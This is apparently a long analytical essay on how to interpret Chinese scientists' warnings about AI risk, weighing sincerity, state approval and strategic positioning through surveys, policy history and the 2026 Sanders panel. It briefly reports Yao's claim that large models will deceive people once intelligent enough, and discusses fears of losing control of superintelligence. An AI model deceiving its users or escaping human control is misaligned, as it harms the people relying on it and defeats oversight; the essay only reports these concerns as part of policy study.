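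The difference over a pause is clearer. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 51 percent of Americans supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. However, the American survey took place about a year earlier, when the open letter asking for a pause was still recent. The figure for regulation is also hard to interpret, because the researchers did not know how often Chinese respondents tell pollsters that the government should regulate whatever they are asked about.

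An advocate of cooperation could quote the 61 percent, and someone who thinks China is indifferent could quote the 64 percent. Both figures describe students at two universities who chose to answer a paid survey in April 2024. They do not show what Chinese people generally believed, let alone what Yao believed. If the students were representative of educated opinion, Yao and Zeng would be in a minority, but they could still be sincere and influential.

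The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026) made the opposite inference, that China lacks worried experts because its public is optimistic. It cited a KPMG survey in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The article explains the optimism well, noting that Chinese people use AI in free apps and driverless taxis and that officials promote it as a source of growth. It also mentions that officials may be silencing pessimists, for example by censoring posts about self-driving car crashes.

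But the article does not answer the question in its headline. It quotes a business professor, a technology writer and a film director, but none of the scientists who have warned about extinction. Zeng's argument for slowing down had appeared in *China Daily* a few weeks earlier, and in *People's Daily* before that. A reader could conclude that China had no "doomers", although the article's evidence was about how ordinary people feel about chatbots and taxis.

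People who give a favourable answer about AI in a survey may still be afraid. Qian (2026), in *Boarding China's Last Bus*, cites a Stanford report in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful. Qian thinks foreigners are wrong to call this enthusiasm, because people who believe a change is inevitable may embrace it out of fear of being left behind. A standard question about benefits and harms cannot distinguish these people from those who are simply pleased about AI.

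### Explanations from ancient culture

Some press coverage in 2026 traced Chinese attitudes to ideas much older than AI. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *Straits Times* reprint of a *New York Times* article by Lily Kuo, Chinese culture sees AI as part of nature, in contrast to the apocalyptic views of the West. Bertrand (2026) gives a more sympathetic version in *What's left for us after AI?*. He argues that Western thinkers place intelligence at the core of what makes us human, so an intelligent machine threatens our idea of ourselves. Chinese tradition, in his account, never gave intelligence that place, so Chinese thinkers start from a different position.

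Bertrand's own examples cast doubt on this as an explanation of how worried people are. One of them, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang, argues that making AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". This is a more alarming view than most American safety researchers hold, since many of them are trying to do exactly that. Zeng, Yao and the cheerful students also share a cultural inheritance, so it cannot explain why some of them are frightened and others are not.

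Culture may still influence how people argue. Graham Webster, quoted by Transformer, sees little in Chinese discussion of the messianic tone of the American story, in which one laboratory leads humanity into a new era. Readers can check this observation against current Chinese writing without assuming anything about what Chinese civilisation has always believed.

Qian's explanation uses events that many Chinese adults remember. In the 1990s the government let unprofitable state enterprises shrink or fail, and more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs by the end of 1999, with the worst losses in the north-east. Over roughly the same decade the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold. Qian argues that people learned from this to regard adapting as the only permissible response to upheaval.

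This account has the advantage of being testable. If memories of the layoffs shape attitudes to AI, people from the north-east should answer differently from people in the Delta, whereas an explanation based on a culture that all Chinese share predicts no such difference. The polls quoted in the press give only national figures, so they can't test this. Qian is also writing mainly about jobs, so even a successful test would do little to explain why a computer scientist fears loss of control.

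Trust in the state is another explanation that does not rely on ancient philosophy. Some Chinese parents told *The New York Times* that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. Kuo's article opens with the idea that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down and arresting those responsible. Many people may feel this way, but the idea assumes that a shutdown would still be possible, and the scientists who warn about loss of control worry that it would not.

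### Quotations for an American argument

Americans often collect Chinese statements to win arguments with other Americans. MIRI, which supports a pause, compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* in April 2026 and issued a new edition in July. *Promising Signals* includes Zeng's UN warning, which is genuine. But someone who wants to know whether China would accept a pause also needs the unpromising signals, which a collection with that title probably leaves out.

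In autumn 2026, Thorbecke reports, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to reach the level at which they too would feel the risks. Xu also doubted whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter such risks, and acknowledged that the industry needed balance. An American who favours racing could leave out those points and quote only the words about speed to show that Chinese companies intend to accelerate whatever happens. A fair collection of Chinese statements from that season would include both Xu and Zeng, and so would be less useful to either side.

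People who argue for racing China on AI have sometimes cited no Chinese source. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered requiring safety tests in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer also has a position in this dispute, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

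How readers interpret the views of Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, depends heavily on which of his statements they select. A month before his newsletter headline about shared risks, he told a congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI. The two statements do not conflict, and in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) he also said that winning would not be enough without getting safety right. But advocates of racing can quote the testimony to support their position, while advocates of cooperation can quote the newsletter.

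Observers can make the same kind of choice with statistics. An opinion column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia AI's finding that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year. SemiAnalysis found published results for only 3.6 percent of Chinese companies' models. The second figure sounds far worse, but both can be true because Concordia AI's five include any developer that reported results for even one release.

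Chinese readers also quote American texts selectively. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House released an AI plan that begins by announcing a race for "global dominance". Opponents of safety guardrails in China could simply quote that first line. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for guardrails.

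## The case that the statements are sincere expert views

In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, an American defence analyst, told a congressional hearing he suspected that China was having no parallel conversation about the risks of AI. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites this remark to illustrate what people assume when they do not read Chinese. The conversation plainly exists. The case for thinking that the scientists taking part believe what they say is that they raised the danger before China's leaders did, have kept developing their views for years, and disagree with one another in ways that people following a script would not.

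### Before the leaders took it up

A Chinese scientist who warned about superintelligence between 2015 and October 2023 was not repeating the government's concerns. Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article in 2015 about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. Sheehan notes that Yao began to mention safety in public talks around 2020, while China's first AI regulations dealt with recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the content they spread. Xi did not endorse the principle of keeping AI under human control until October 2023.

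Yao's warnings also became more frequent and urgent in 2023, and later more specific. According to MIRI, he said shortly after CnAISDA's founding in 2025 that large models would deceive people once they were intelligent enough.

An early survey suggests that the worry went beyond a few famous scientists. Zeng Yi's team collected 1,032 anonymous questionnaires in China between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, for *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). About 68 percent of respondents thought strong AI, defined as AGI and superintelligence together, would pose an existential risk, but 77 percent thought people should develop it. Both figures were slightly higher among the 63 respondents who held honours from Chinese scientific bodies. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned uncontrollability.

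Respondents cannot use anonymous answers to impress a foreign colleague or a ministry, so these answers are in one way better evidence of belief than a signed letter. But the team shared the questionnaire through its own WeChat contacts, who had probably heard more about AI risk than most people. Respondents who worked in AI were also less likely than the others to see an existential risk. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years, so they could worry about it without having to change what they were doing.

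The elite students surveyed in 2024 were far less worried, but this does not show that concern had collapsed. Zeng and Sun asked specifically about strong AI, and a student could think that strong AI would be dangerous but will never be built.

The early dates show that the leadership did not invent the concern, though they are weaker evidence about statements since 2023. Foreigners also hear mainly from people whose opinions the authorities tolerate. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. Scientists can warn about runaway AI without accusing the government of anything, which may be one reason they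 are able to speak about it. Their published views may therefore be sincere but leave out what they think about the state's own uses of AI.

### Huang, Zhang and Zhou

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* provides the most detailed evidence in English about what individual scientists believe. It is a close reading of three scientists who have had less Western coverage than Yao or Zeng.

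Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research organisation. In his 2015 Chinese-language article, he saw no fundamental barrier to building a superbrain. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that nobody yet knew whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he co-authored the AGI paper that readers usually attribute to Gao Wen. In 2023 he signed the international letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest models.

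By mid-2025 Huang was instead recommending faster work on defences. He told an interviewer that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it was too sharp. In the same interview he said the pause letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. This was implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. His forecasts have been more consistent than his recommendations. In both 2015 and 2024, he expected AI to reach human level around 2045.

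Zhang Bo, who helped establish Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978, is more worried about the technology that already exists. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said people had lost control of robots while machine intelligence was still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines came close to human intelligence. He was referring to neural networks, which he considers fragile and hard to explain. He dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, but thought deepfake fraud was already serious. He has also warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has some commercial reason to stress the danger.

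Zhou Bowen worked at IBM in the United States for more than a decade, then led AI at the online retailer JD.com before taking over Shanghai AI Lab. He says he has been thinking about AGI since 2016, although his public comments on safety are more recent. His best-known idea, the "AI-45° Law", is that safety and capability should advance equally, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He proposed it soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, published a similar graph, and may have taken the idea from it.

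Zhou and his colleagues also proposed a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which sorts safety techniques into three layers. The lowest layer contains basic training that makes a system approximately follow human values. The middle layer contains ways to intervene in the system and correct it. The top layer contains methods that let the system examine its own actions and its understanding of what people want.

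These statements differ too much to be versions of one message. Zhang thinks a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent, so complete obedience conflicts with intelligence. Zhou's research is based on the assumption that safety can keep pace with capability. Huang has supported both a pause and a faster build-up of defences. A government would not have chosen Zhang's speech at Wuzhen to reassure foreigners, or Huang's hopes for a kinder superbrain to frighten them.

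### Ideas that are not fully worked out

The close reading is sympathetic to all three men, but finds that their views sometimes seem "not fully thought-through". In the 2021 paper that Huang co-authored, "consciousness" sometimes means an ability to learn, which he and his co-authors want AGI to develop, and sometimes a quality that would let AGI escape human control. The paper calls evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, a feasible way to give AGI human values. A paragraph later, it says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult, and that only emulating a whole brain would work.

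Zhou's ladder has weaknesses too. It puts machine unlearning, which makes a model forget something, in the lowest layer and training on human feedback in the middle one, though both often adjust a trained model in similar ways. It also lists mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a network's internal workings, as an available technique, though it is still mostly a research goal. Zhou has since described a shift from making AI safe to making safe AI. But the training of SafeWork-R1, the main model from that effort, does not clearly differ from that of other models.

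This untidiness counts somewhat against the statements being scripted, because an official drafting a text for foreigners would probably have removed the contradictions. But a scientist who had taken up a fashionable subject without studying it closely could also be expected to produce them. The close reading suggests that some Chinese experts may comment on AI safety to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, and that this is more likely when their engagement is recent and has little substance.

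By that test, Huang's record is mixed, because he has written about the subject for more than a decade but BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhou took up the subject later, but his laboratory does a great deal of safety research. Zhang seems the most convincing of the three despite his commercial interest, because his main complaint concerns technical faults in systems he has studied for most of his career.

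None of this fits well with the suspicion that the statements are meant to trick foreigners into thinking China is careful. The three men spoke mostly in Chinese, so their statements have mainly affected Chinese public opinion, according to the close reading.

### Several Chinese views

In a November 2026 *Financial Times* article, which *Al Bayan* also published in Arabic, Samm Sacks argues more broadly against treating Chinese opinion as uniform. She often hears Western commentators say that American safety researchers want to protect humanity, whereas China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks this contrast ignores the range of views inside China, and that people use it as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States.

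Sacks acknowledges that political control is central to Chinese regulation, citing the September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. But in the same month, a report linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China described risks ranging from attacks on power and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. Sacks says a reader could easily mistake the report for an American or European document.

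Her other examples are about more ordinary harms. Chinese courts have ruled in favour of people who lost their jobs to AI. A group of academics with government ties has proposed shifting the burden of proof from victims to AI providers, who would have to show that they were not responsible for harm. Some companies were so anxious to comply with a new rule on companion chatbots that they withdrew AI agents from app stores.

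Most of this evidence concerns regulators, courts and companies, so it cannot show whether Huang or Yao is sincere. It supports the sincere reading indirectly, because scientists can only repeat an official line if officials have agreed on one. When a minister and a regulator emphasise different dangers in the same month, a scientist has more room to choose which dangers to discuss.

The different Chinese views are not equally influential, however. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), of the American organisation Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that China's main debate is between political control and rapid AI adoption. She finds a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, but thinks it has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial agencies. If so, a scientist who wanted to please powerful officials would do better to talk about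 deepfakes or AI in factories than about extinction.

### The words that Western colleagues like

A sceptic could accept the early dates and the disagreements and still doubt that the statements are sincere. Chinese scientists have published in Western journals for decades and know which phrases their colleagues there reward. Like other authors, they declare that they have no conflict of interest and affirm the value of diversity, and a sentence about existential risk may be another such phrase. If so, its presence in a paper from Peking University shows that the paper's authors know the Western literature, but proves little about what they believe and even less about what Chinese scientists in general believe.

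This is the best objection to reading the statements as sincere, partly because it could be true even if no one is lying on orders. It was also hard to answer in 2023, when English-language readers had seen mostly open letters, joint papers and a few translated remarks.

Much of the more recent evidence counts against the view that the statements are meant to please Westerners. Huang's and Zhang's Chinese speeches did not have to satisfy a Western reviewer. Chinese researchers now publish far more technical work on safety than they did in 2023, which takes more effort than adding a sentence to a paper. Some people who worry about AI have also been openly rude about Western laboratories. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a blog post, translated by Irene Zhang, that was mainly about jobs and the concentration of power rather than extinction, but it was clearly not meant to flatter Americans.

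Gao Wen's recent remarks are evidence for both sides. On 2 December 2026 he told an international forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes these remarks from the *South China Morning Post*. A scientist who only wanted to please Western safety researchers would not have said this just after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

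But the speech supports the sceptic's warning about phrases in papers. For years Western readers have quoted the 2021 paper as Gao's prediction of catastrophe, and anyone who took its famous sentence as a guide to his priorities would have expected a different speech. The paper and the speech are still compatible, since Gao regards AGI as distant and wants regulation to make AI trustworthy.

Signatures can be equally poor guides. Sheehan reports that Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, signed the 2024 Beijing statement on red lines. One of those lines ruled out AI that improves itself autonomously. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This might not cross the line if people approve each step, but no one would have expected it from Zhang's signature.

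A wider group of experts also seems to be following neither Western safety researchers nor Chinese officials. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that China's technology and policy communities were sceptical of calls for a slowdown but did not reject them outright, even as officials pushed back. People repeating a foreign or official line would probably have taken a clearer position.

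### Western warnings in the Chinese media

Chinese websites explain Western warnings about AI to Chinese readers, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese interest in AI risk were only a performance for foreigners. In a May 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on leave to work on AI governance, examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed at least one of four Western essays: "Situational Awareness", "Superintelligence Strategy", "AI 2027" and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology". All four predict superintelligent AI within a few years.

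"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and, by Duff's estimate, over a million readers. "Situational Awareness" drew 13 articles and "Superintelligence Strategy" only six. The articles appeared mostly on technology and finance sites, and state-affiliated organisations took little interest. Duff classified 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay they described.

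The articles were much less complete on politics. Only 43 percent mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays, and among articles about Amodei's essay only 18 percent did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial site, translated nearly all of that essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Readers of another account, which called Amodei "gentle and elegant", might have questioned that description if they had seen what he wrote about their government.

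Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts themselves, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some articles did discuss the political passages. He also suggests that Chinese readers may be more interested in technology than in geopolitics. In May, he concluded that the state had no coherent narrative about transformative AI. Lee reports that by September the foreign ministry was dismissing American proposals for a slowdown as "fearmongering", so editors may have become more careful since.

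Duff's study is good evidence that the ideas circulate in China without any foreigner arranging it. Chinese editors found the essays, often quickly, and thought their readers would want them. The study is much weaker evidence that those readers agree with the essays. A neutral summary is not an endorsement, and "Situational Awareness" received a second wave of coverage because its author's hedge fund had done well. Duff also started from four Western essays, so he could not have found ideas that began in China, and he did not measure how much of the Chinese discussion of AI is about safety.

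Many of the scientists' ideas came from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment presents CnAISDA as an example of how international ideas about AI safety can spread into a different political system. But most Western researchers who fear superintelligence also learned the argument by reading it.

Chinese scientists also differ from part of the Western account. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, quoted by Thompson, finds that they tend to expect human-level AI to develop through contact with the physical world rather than through a rapid explosion of self-improving software. Qian suspects that China's strength in manufacturing and its shortage of chips have shaped this expectation. Someone with this expectation can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still think there are decades left to prevent it.

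## The case that the statements are approved by the state

The scientists who warn that humans could lose control of AI work at institutions that the Party oversees, and state newspapers print some of their warnings. Western readers often conclude that the state approves of what they say. Approval could mean that the state tolerates a statement, that someone in authority cleared it beforehand, or that officials asked for it. Officials approve any statement they ask for and tolerate any statement they approve, so readers can easily mistake evidence of tolerance for evidence of a request.

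Tolerance is the easiest form of state approval to establish. If a warning stays online and its author keeps his job, the state has at least tolerated it. Zeng Yi has talked about extinction in public since 2023 and still runs an institute, whereas the authorities suspended the law professor Lao Dongyan's social media account after she criticised a national identification system.

To show that the state approved a statement, an analyst needs evidence that someone reviewed it in advance. Chinese academics need their university's permission to join foreign events, even online ones, so a professor who addresses an American audience probably had permission to attend. But the university may not have read the speech, and its permission does not mean that the Politburo also gave permission.

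Requests from officials are the hardest form of approval to show, because officials rarely publish their instructions. Outsiders can look for a pattern, such as several scientists adopting a new phrase within days while Chinese diplomats press the same point, then all dropping it later. Odd or personal arguments are evidence against a request, because an official who wanted a message delivered would probably keep it simple.

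Whether Beijing asked for a statement matters to a foreign government, because only a statement it asked for comes close to a diplomatic message. Even people who study these institutions closely often cannot tell. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the leaders of CnAISDA, the safety association, had "credibly claimed" government support, but found the exact relationship unclear.

### How advisers' words become policy

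Scholars help make Chinese AI policy, so a scientist's words can also carry official meaning even if no one approved them. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the provisions in China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots back to their sources.

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, something changes in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then shape whether the change counts as a problem, and what sort. In the third layer, which he calls the "world of ideas", scholars, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue about what to do. Finally, ministries and Party bodies turn some of the proposals into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. For example, the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's worry about who controls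 the news, but they also protect delivery workers, because academics and journalists had documented how algorithms were endangering them.

Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail, as he had managed the Covid lockdowns, although foreigners often assume that Xi makes all the important decisions. State media did not describe Xi as directing the rules, and many provisions could be traced to think tanks and academics. Xue Lan is one of the scholars Sheehan singles out.

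If this account is right, a lecture by Xue can be a clue to future policy even if no official has seen it. The Cyberspace Administration often uses outside experts when it drafts rules, so a lecturer may know what is in the next draft. Scholars also avoid proposals that contradict Xi's expressed wishes, so they usually propose in public only what they think the leadership could accept. This does not show that officials want foreigners to hear the lecture.

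Sheehan's account has limits here because he was writing in July 2023 about rules that mostly concern online content. He thought the debate was unusually open because the questions were technical and ministries had not yet built up interests to defend. He also noted that scholars have less latitude on politically sensitive subjects. Xi has since spoken about loss of control himself, so scientists may have less room to disagree about it than they had in 2023, and their agreement with him is weaker evidence of what they think.

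### The history of "always under human control"

The clearest case of experts' wording reaching China's top leaders is the call to keep AI "always under human control". A committee that Xue chaired, and that included Zeng, used the phrase in 2021.

The committee was not independent of the state. It was set up by the office in charge of carrying out the national AI development plan, according to the introduction to the committee's 2019 governance principles. The principles were meant to make AI safe, controllable and reliable, the same three qualities Xi had asked for in a speech the year before.

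Its ethical norms followed on 25 September 2021. In CSET's English version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the sentence about human control ends a passage on people's rights to refuse a service that uses AI, and to leave an interaction with it or shut the system down at any time. The passage seems to be about ordinary users and operators and does not mention superintelligence. The norms set no penalties for breaking them.

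China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs soon used similar wording. Its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021) said that AI weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. Diplomats had been discussing human control of weapons for years, so the ministry may not have taken the idea from the committee.

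The link is much clearer in the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), which tells governments to require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans". It also asks for improvements in the completeness, timeliness, consistency, normalisation and accuracy of data. The Chinese text of the 2021 norms lists the same five qualities in the same order, so the drafters almost certainly used the norms. They seem to have used the military paper too, because the sentence about human control repeats that paper's warning against the premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences.

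Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech on 18 October 2023, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Chinese text of the Initiative repeats the committee's sixteen-character clause exactly (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下), though English translations vary slightly. The same sentence lists four qualities AI should have, which are that people can review, monitor, trace and trust it. All four appear in the same order in a similar list of six in the norms.

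The wording therefore went from an expert committee to a government paper and then to Xi in about two years. Outsiders do not know who wrote the original sentence. It may have been Xue, Zeng, another member or a ministry official who assisted them. Even so, the order was the reverse of the usual picture, in which the state decides on a message and scientists deliver it. When Xue or Zeng uses the phrase today, he could be following Xi's line or repeating what his own committee wrote.

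Zeng came much closer to delivering a message in *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022), which explained the 2022 position paper to foreign readers of *China Daily* a week after the paper came out. He signed the article as a member of the committee. He praised the paper's vision, listed the 2021 norms among the national guidelines behind it, and repeated its objection to "exclusive groups". Zeng had sat on the committee that supplied some of the paper's wording, and he was now presenting the paper on the state's behalf, or at least in its support.

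In the article, he says that AI should remain under "meaningful human control" but doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Eight months later, he warned the UN Security Council about both. This is some evidence that the extinction warning was his own addition, since he didn't include it when he was explaining what the government had said.

The phrase also changed meaning as it moved up the hierarchy. In 2021 it appeared in a passage about people's right to stop using an AI system. By 2023 it described a duty for developers, and in July 2026 Xi used it in a speech that also called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The shared wording doesn't show that the committee was already worried about losing control of AI in 2021.

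The state has adopted wording from companies as well as from scientists. Sheehan reports that Tencent, a technology company, popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a more innocuous name for deepfakes, and that regulators then used it in the title of their 2022 rules. Tencent had an obvious commercial reason to prefer the new term, so the state's adoption of someone's wording does not prove that they had no interest of their own in proposing it.

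### MIRI's two lists

MIRI interprets the statements as signals from the state and sees them as grounds for hope. The April 2026 edition of its memo *Promising Signals* lists eleven statements or short groups of statements. The introduction describes them as "demonstrating their desire to coordinate on the problem of AI", where "their" refers to both the Chinese government and prominent figures. MIRI selected statements that supported this conclusion.

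The July edition has twelve items, ten of them carried over. MIRI added Xi's speech on loss of control, which it put first, and remarks by Zeng and Xue from a panel in Washington. It dropped an *Economist* article that interpreted the Third Plenum clause as the clearest sign yet that Xi was taking the "doomers" seriously. MIRI doesn't explain the changes, but they improved the list, because Xi's own words are better evidence of his position than a magazine's interpretation of a committee document.

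Seven of the memo's twelve July items are statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats or ministries, or agreements that China joined. The other five are about scientists and scholars, including the leaders of CnAISDA. The memo gives each speaker's title but does not discuss whether the scientists speak for the government. Someone reading straight through will probably take all twelve as China's position.

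The two groups say different things, however. The officials ask for a global framework, early warning systems and human control. Xi also agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, the most concrete commitment on the list. None of the official statements mentions extinction or proposes a pause in development. Only Zeng has supported a pause, the measure closest to MIRI's own goal, by signing the 2023 open letter.

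The list gives readers a good way to test whether Zeng was delivering an official message, although MIRI does not use it this way. They can compare his remarks with those of China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, who spoke at the same Security Council meeting in July 2023. Zhang said AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zeng warned of extinction and told the council that nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humanity.

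Zeng went well beyond the ambassador's message, which makes it less likely that officials had asked him to reinforce it. Someone who thinks his remarks were a state signal could answer that governments sometimes let an academic say what a diplomat can't, to see how others react. That is possible, but it would be more convincing if Chinese diplomats had soon followed with a proposal about superintelligence. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, published Zeng's remarks the next day, so officials evidently tolerated them and an editor approved them for print, but there is no evidence in the record that anyone requested them.

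### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion on Capitol Hill about the existential threat from AI. Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Sanders introduced Xue as the chair of the national expert committee and Zeng as a member. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* provides a transcript.

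Xue sometimes sounded like a government representative. Asked what China was doing about AI risk, he said regulators act quickly, correct mistakes later, work with companies and avoid heavy punishment unless there is clear danger to the public. He said "we" had organised Chinese companies to sign safety commitments. He also said the two countries should help poorer ones catch up in AI, which is part of Xi's 2023 Initiative. But he admitted the Chinese system had "weaknesses and problems here and there".

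Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) opened its account of Xue's remarks with his statement that the US-China race was an "inaccurate narrative". Xue said that companies everywhere were competing to build the best safe and reliable model, and that a newcomer with a disruptive innovation could still overtake the leaders. He acknowledged the rivalry between the two governments but wanted "safe zones" where their scientists could develop safety standards together.

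Zeng sounded less like an official. He stood by a public statement calling for a stop to superintelligence, saying that nobody has a scientifically proven way to keep it safe. He said Xue and Tegmark also supported the statement. Citing the work of the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, he argued that a provably 100 percent safe AI may be impossible. This argument is shaky, because their results rule out a general method that settles every case, but engineers can still prove specific properties of specific systems. He then disagreed with Krueger, saying that a superintelligence might turn out "super altruistic" if people set it a better example in how they treat other animals.

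Zeng described new Chinese rules on chatbots that imitate people, but he also called for scientists to keep a "very independent role" and to speak from science instead of self-interest. A ministry seems unlikely to have asked for that, although a government spokesman could say the same. Neither Zeng nor Xue claimed to speak for the government or made an offer on its behalf.

There is better evidence that Chinese institutions were content with the event. A week later, Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, publicised it in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). That shows open tolerance, and Tsinghua had probably given Xue permission to take part. The event took place two weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing, but the invitation came from Sanders, who had the summit in mind, so the timing need not mean that the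 Chinese state asked Xue to take part.

Critics mostly judged the two men by their positions. Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials" and pointed out that the science ministry backs Xue's committee. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described them as "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party", citing Tsinghua's funding and military ties. Both articles appeared before the panel, so neither was based on what was said there. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", in a post quoted by Domino Theory.

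Later commentators paid little more attention to the remarks. Butler's *Bernie the Dupe*, a *Wall Street Journal* opinion newsletter, presented the event as a proposal to trust the Communist Party and named neither scientist. Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026) gave them a rank that neither holds. According to Pekingnology, a *Washington Post* editorial called them academics but said they had argued for involving the United Nations. In fact, Xue had mentioned UN bodies among the efforts that were "not enough and not very effective".

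The critics were right about the affiliations, but Xue's committee post is no evidence that he was following instructions that evening.

Supporters of the meeting treated Xue and Zeng as scientists. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, called them prominent academics and thought the discussion was largely sound and based on evidence. Sanders said that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones (Semafor, *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI*, 2026). That is a fair defence of holding the meeting. But MIRI used the meeting in July as evidence that Beijing wants to cooperate, and this defence does not support that use, because the more independent Xue and Zeng are, the less their remarks show about the government's intentions.

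If Xue and Zeng spoke for the Party, then the Party had told an American audience that development of superintelligence should stop, and Washington had reason to take an interest. None of the critics drew that conclusion, because they did not think the message was sincere. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, told Stoll that China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

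## The case that the statements are strategic positioning

Lonsdale's remark summarizes the strategic reading. Observers have suggested that the scientists' warnings could help China gain a say in international rules, build influence in developing countries, win relief from American chip controls, get access to Western safety research, and slow American AI development. Most of their evidence is about the Chinese government, and many observers apply it to the scientists without explaining why.

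### What China might gain

The best-supported claim is that the Chinese government wants a place wherever countries write the rules for AI. Chinese officials have said so themselves, and Sheehan notes that they have repeatedly worried about exclusion from international governance. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes the aim as an equal role where countries set standards. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) treats Xi's July speech in Shanghai as part of a soft-power competition with the United States. All three accounts are about leaders and officials.

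Others have extended the claim to scientists. Fox News reported that Xue and Zeng had both championed governance models that would give China a larger part in writing global rules, and mentioned that Zeng helped to develop UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Zeng's UNESCO work is evidence that he takes part in making rules, but UNESCO used experts from many countries. Pekingnology records that Bessent responded to the Sanders panel by saying that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. His response treated two professors speaking by video link as a nation setting that standard.

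The Carnegie Endowment describes CnAISDA as the culmination of "years of strategic positioning" by policy entrepreneurs, among them Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. But it means positioning within China's own system of AI governance, and in the same paper it says that the experts "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". The two descriptions are compatible, since someone who believes in a danger has good reason to seek influence at home, though a hostile reader could easily quote only the first.

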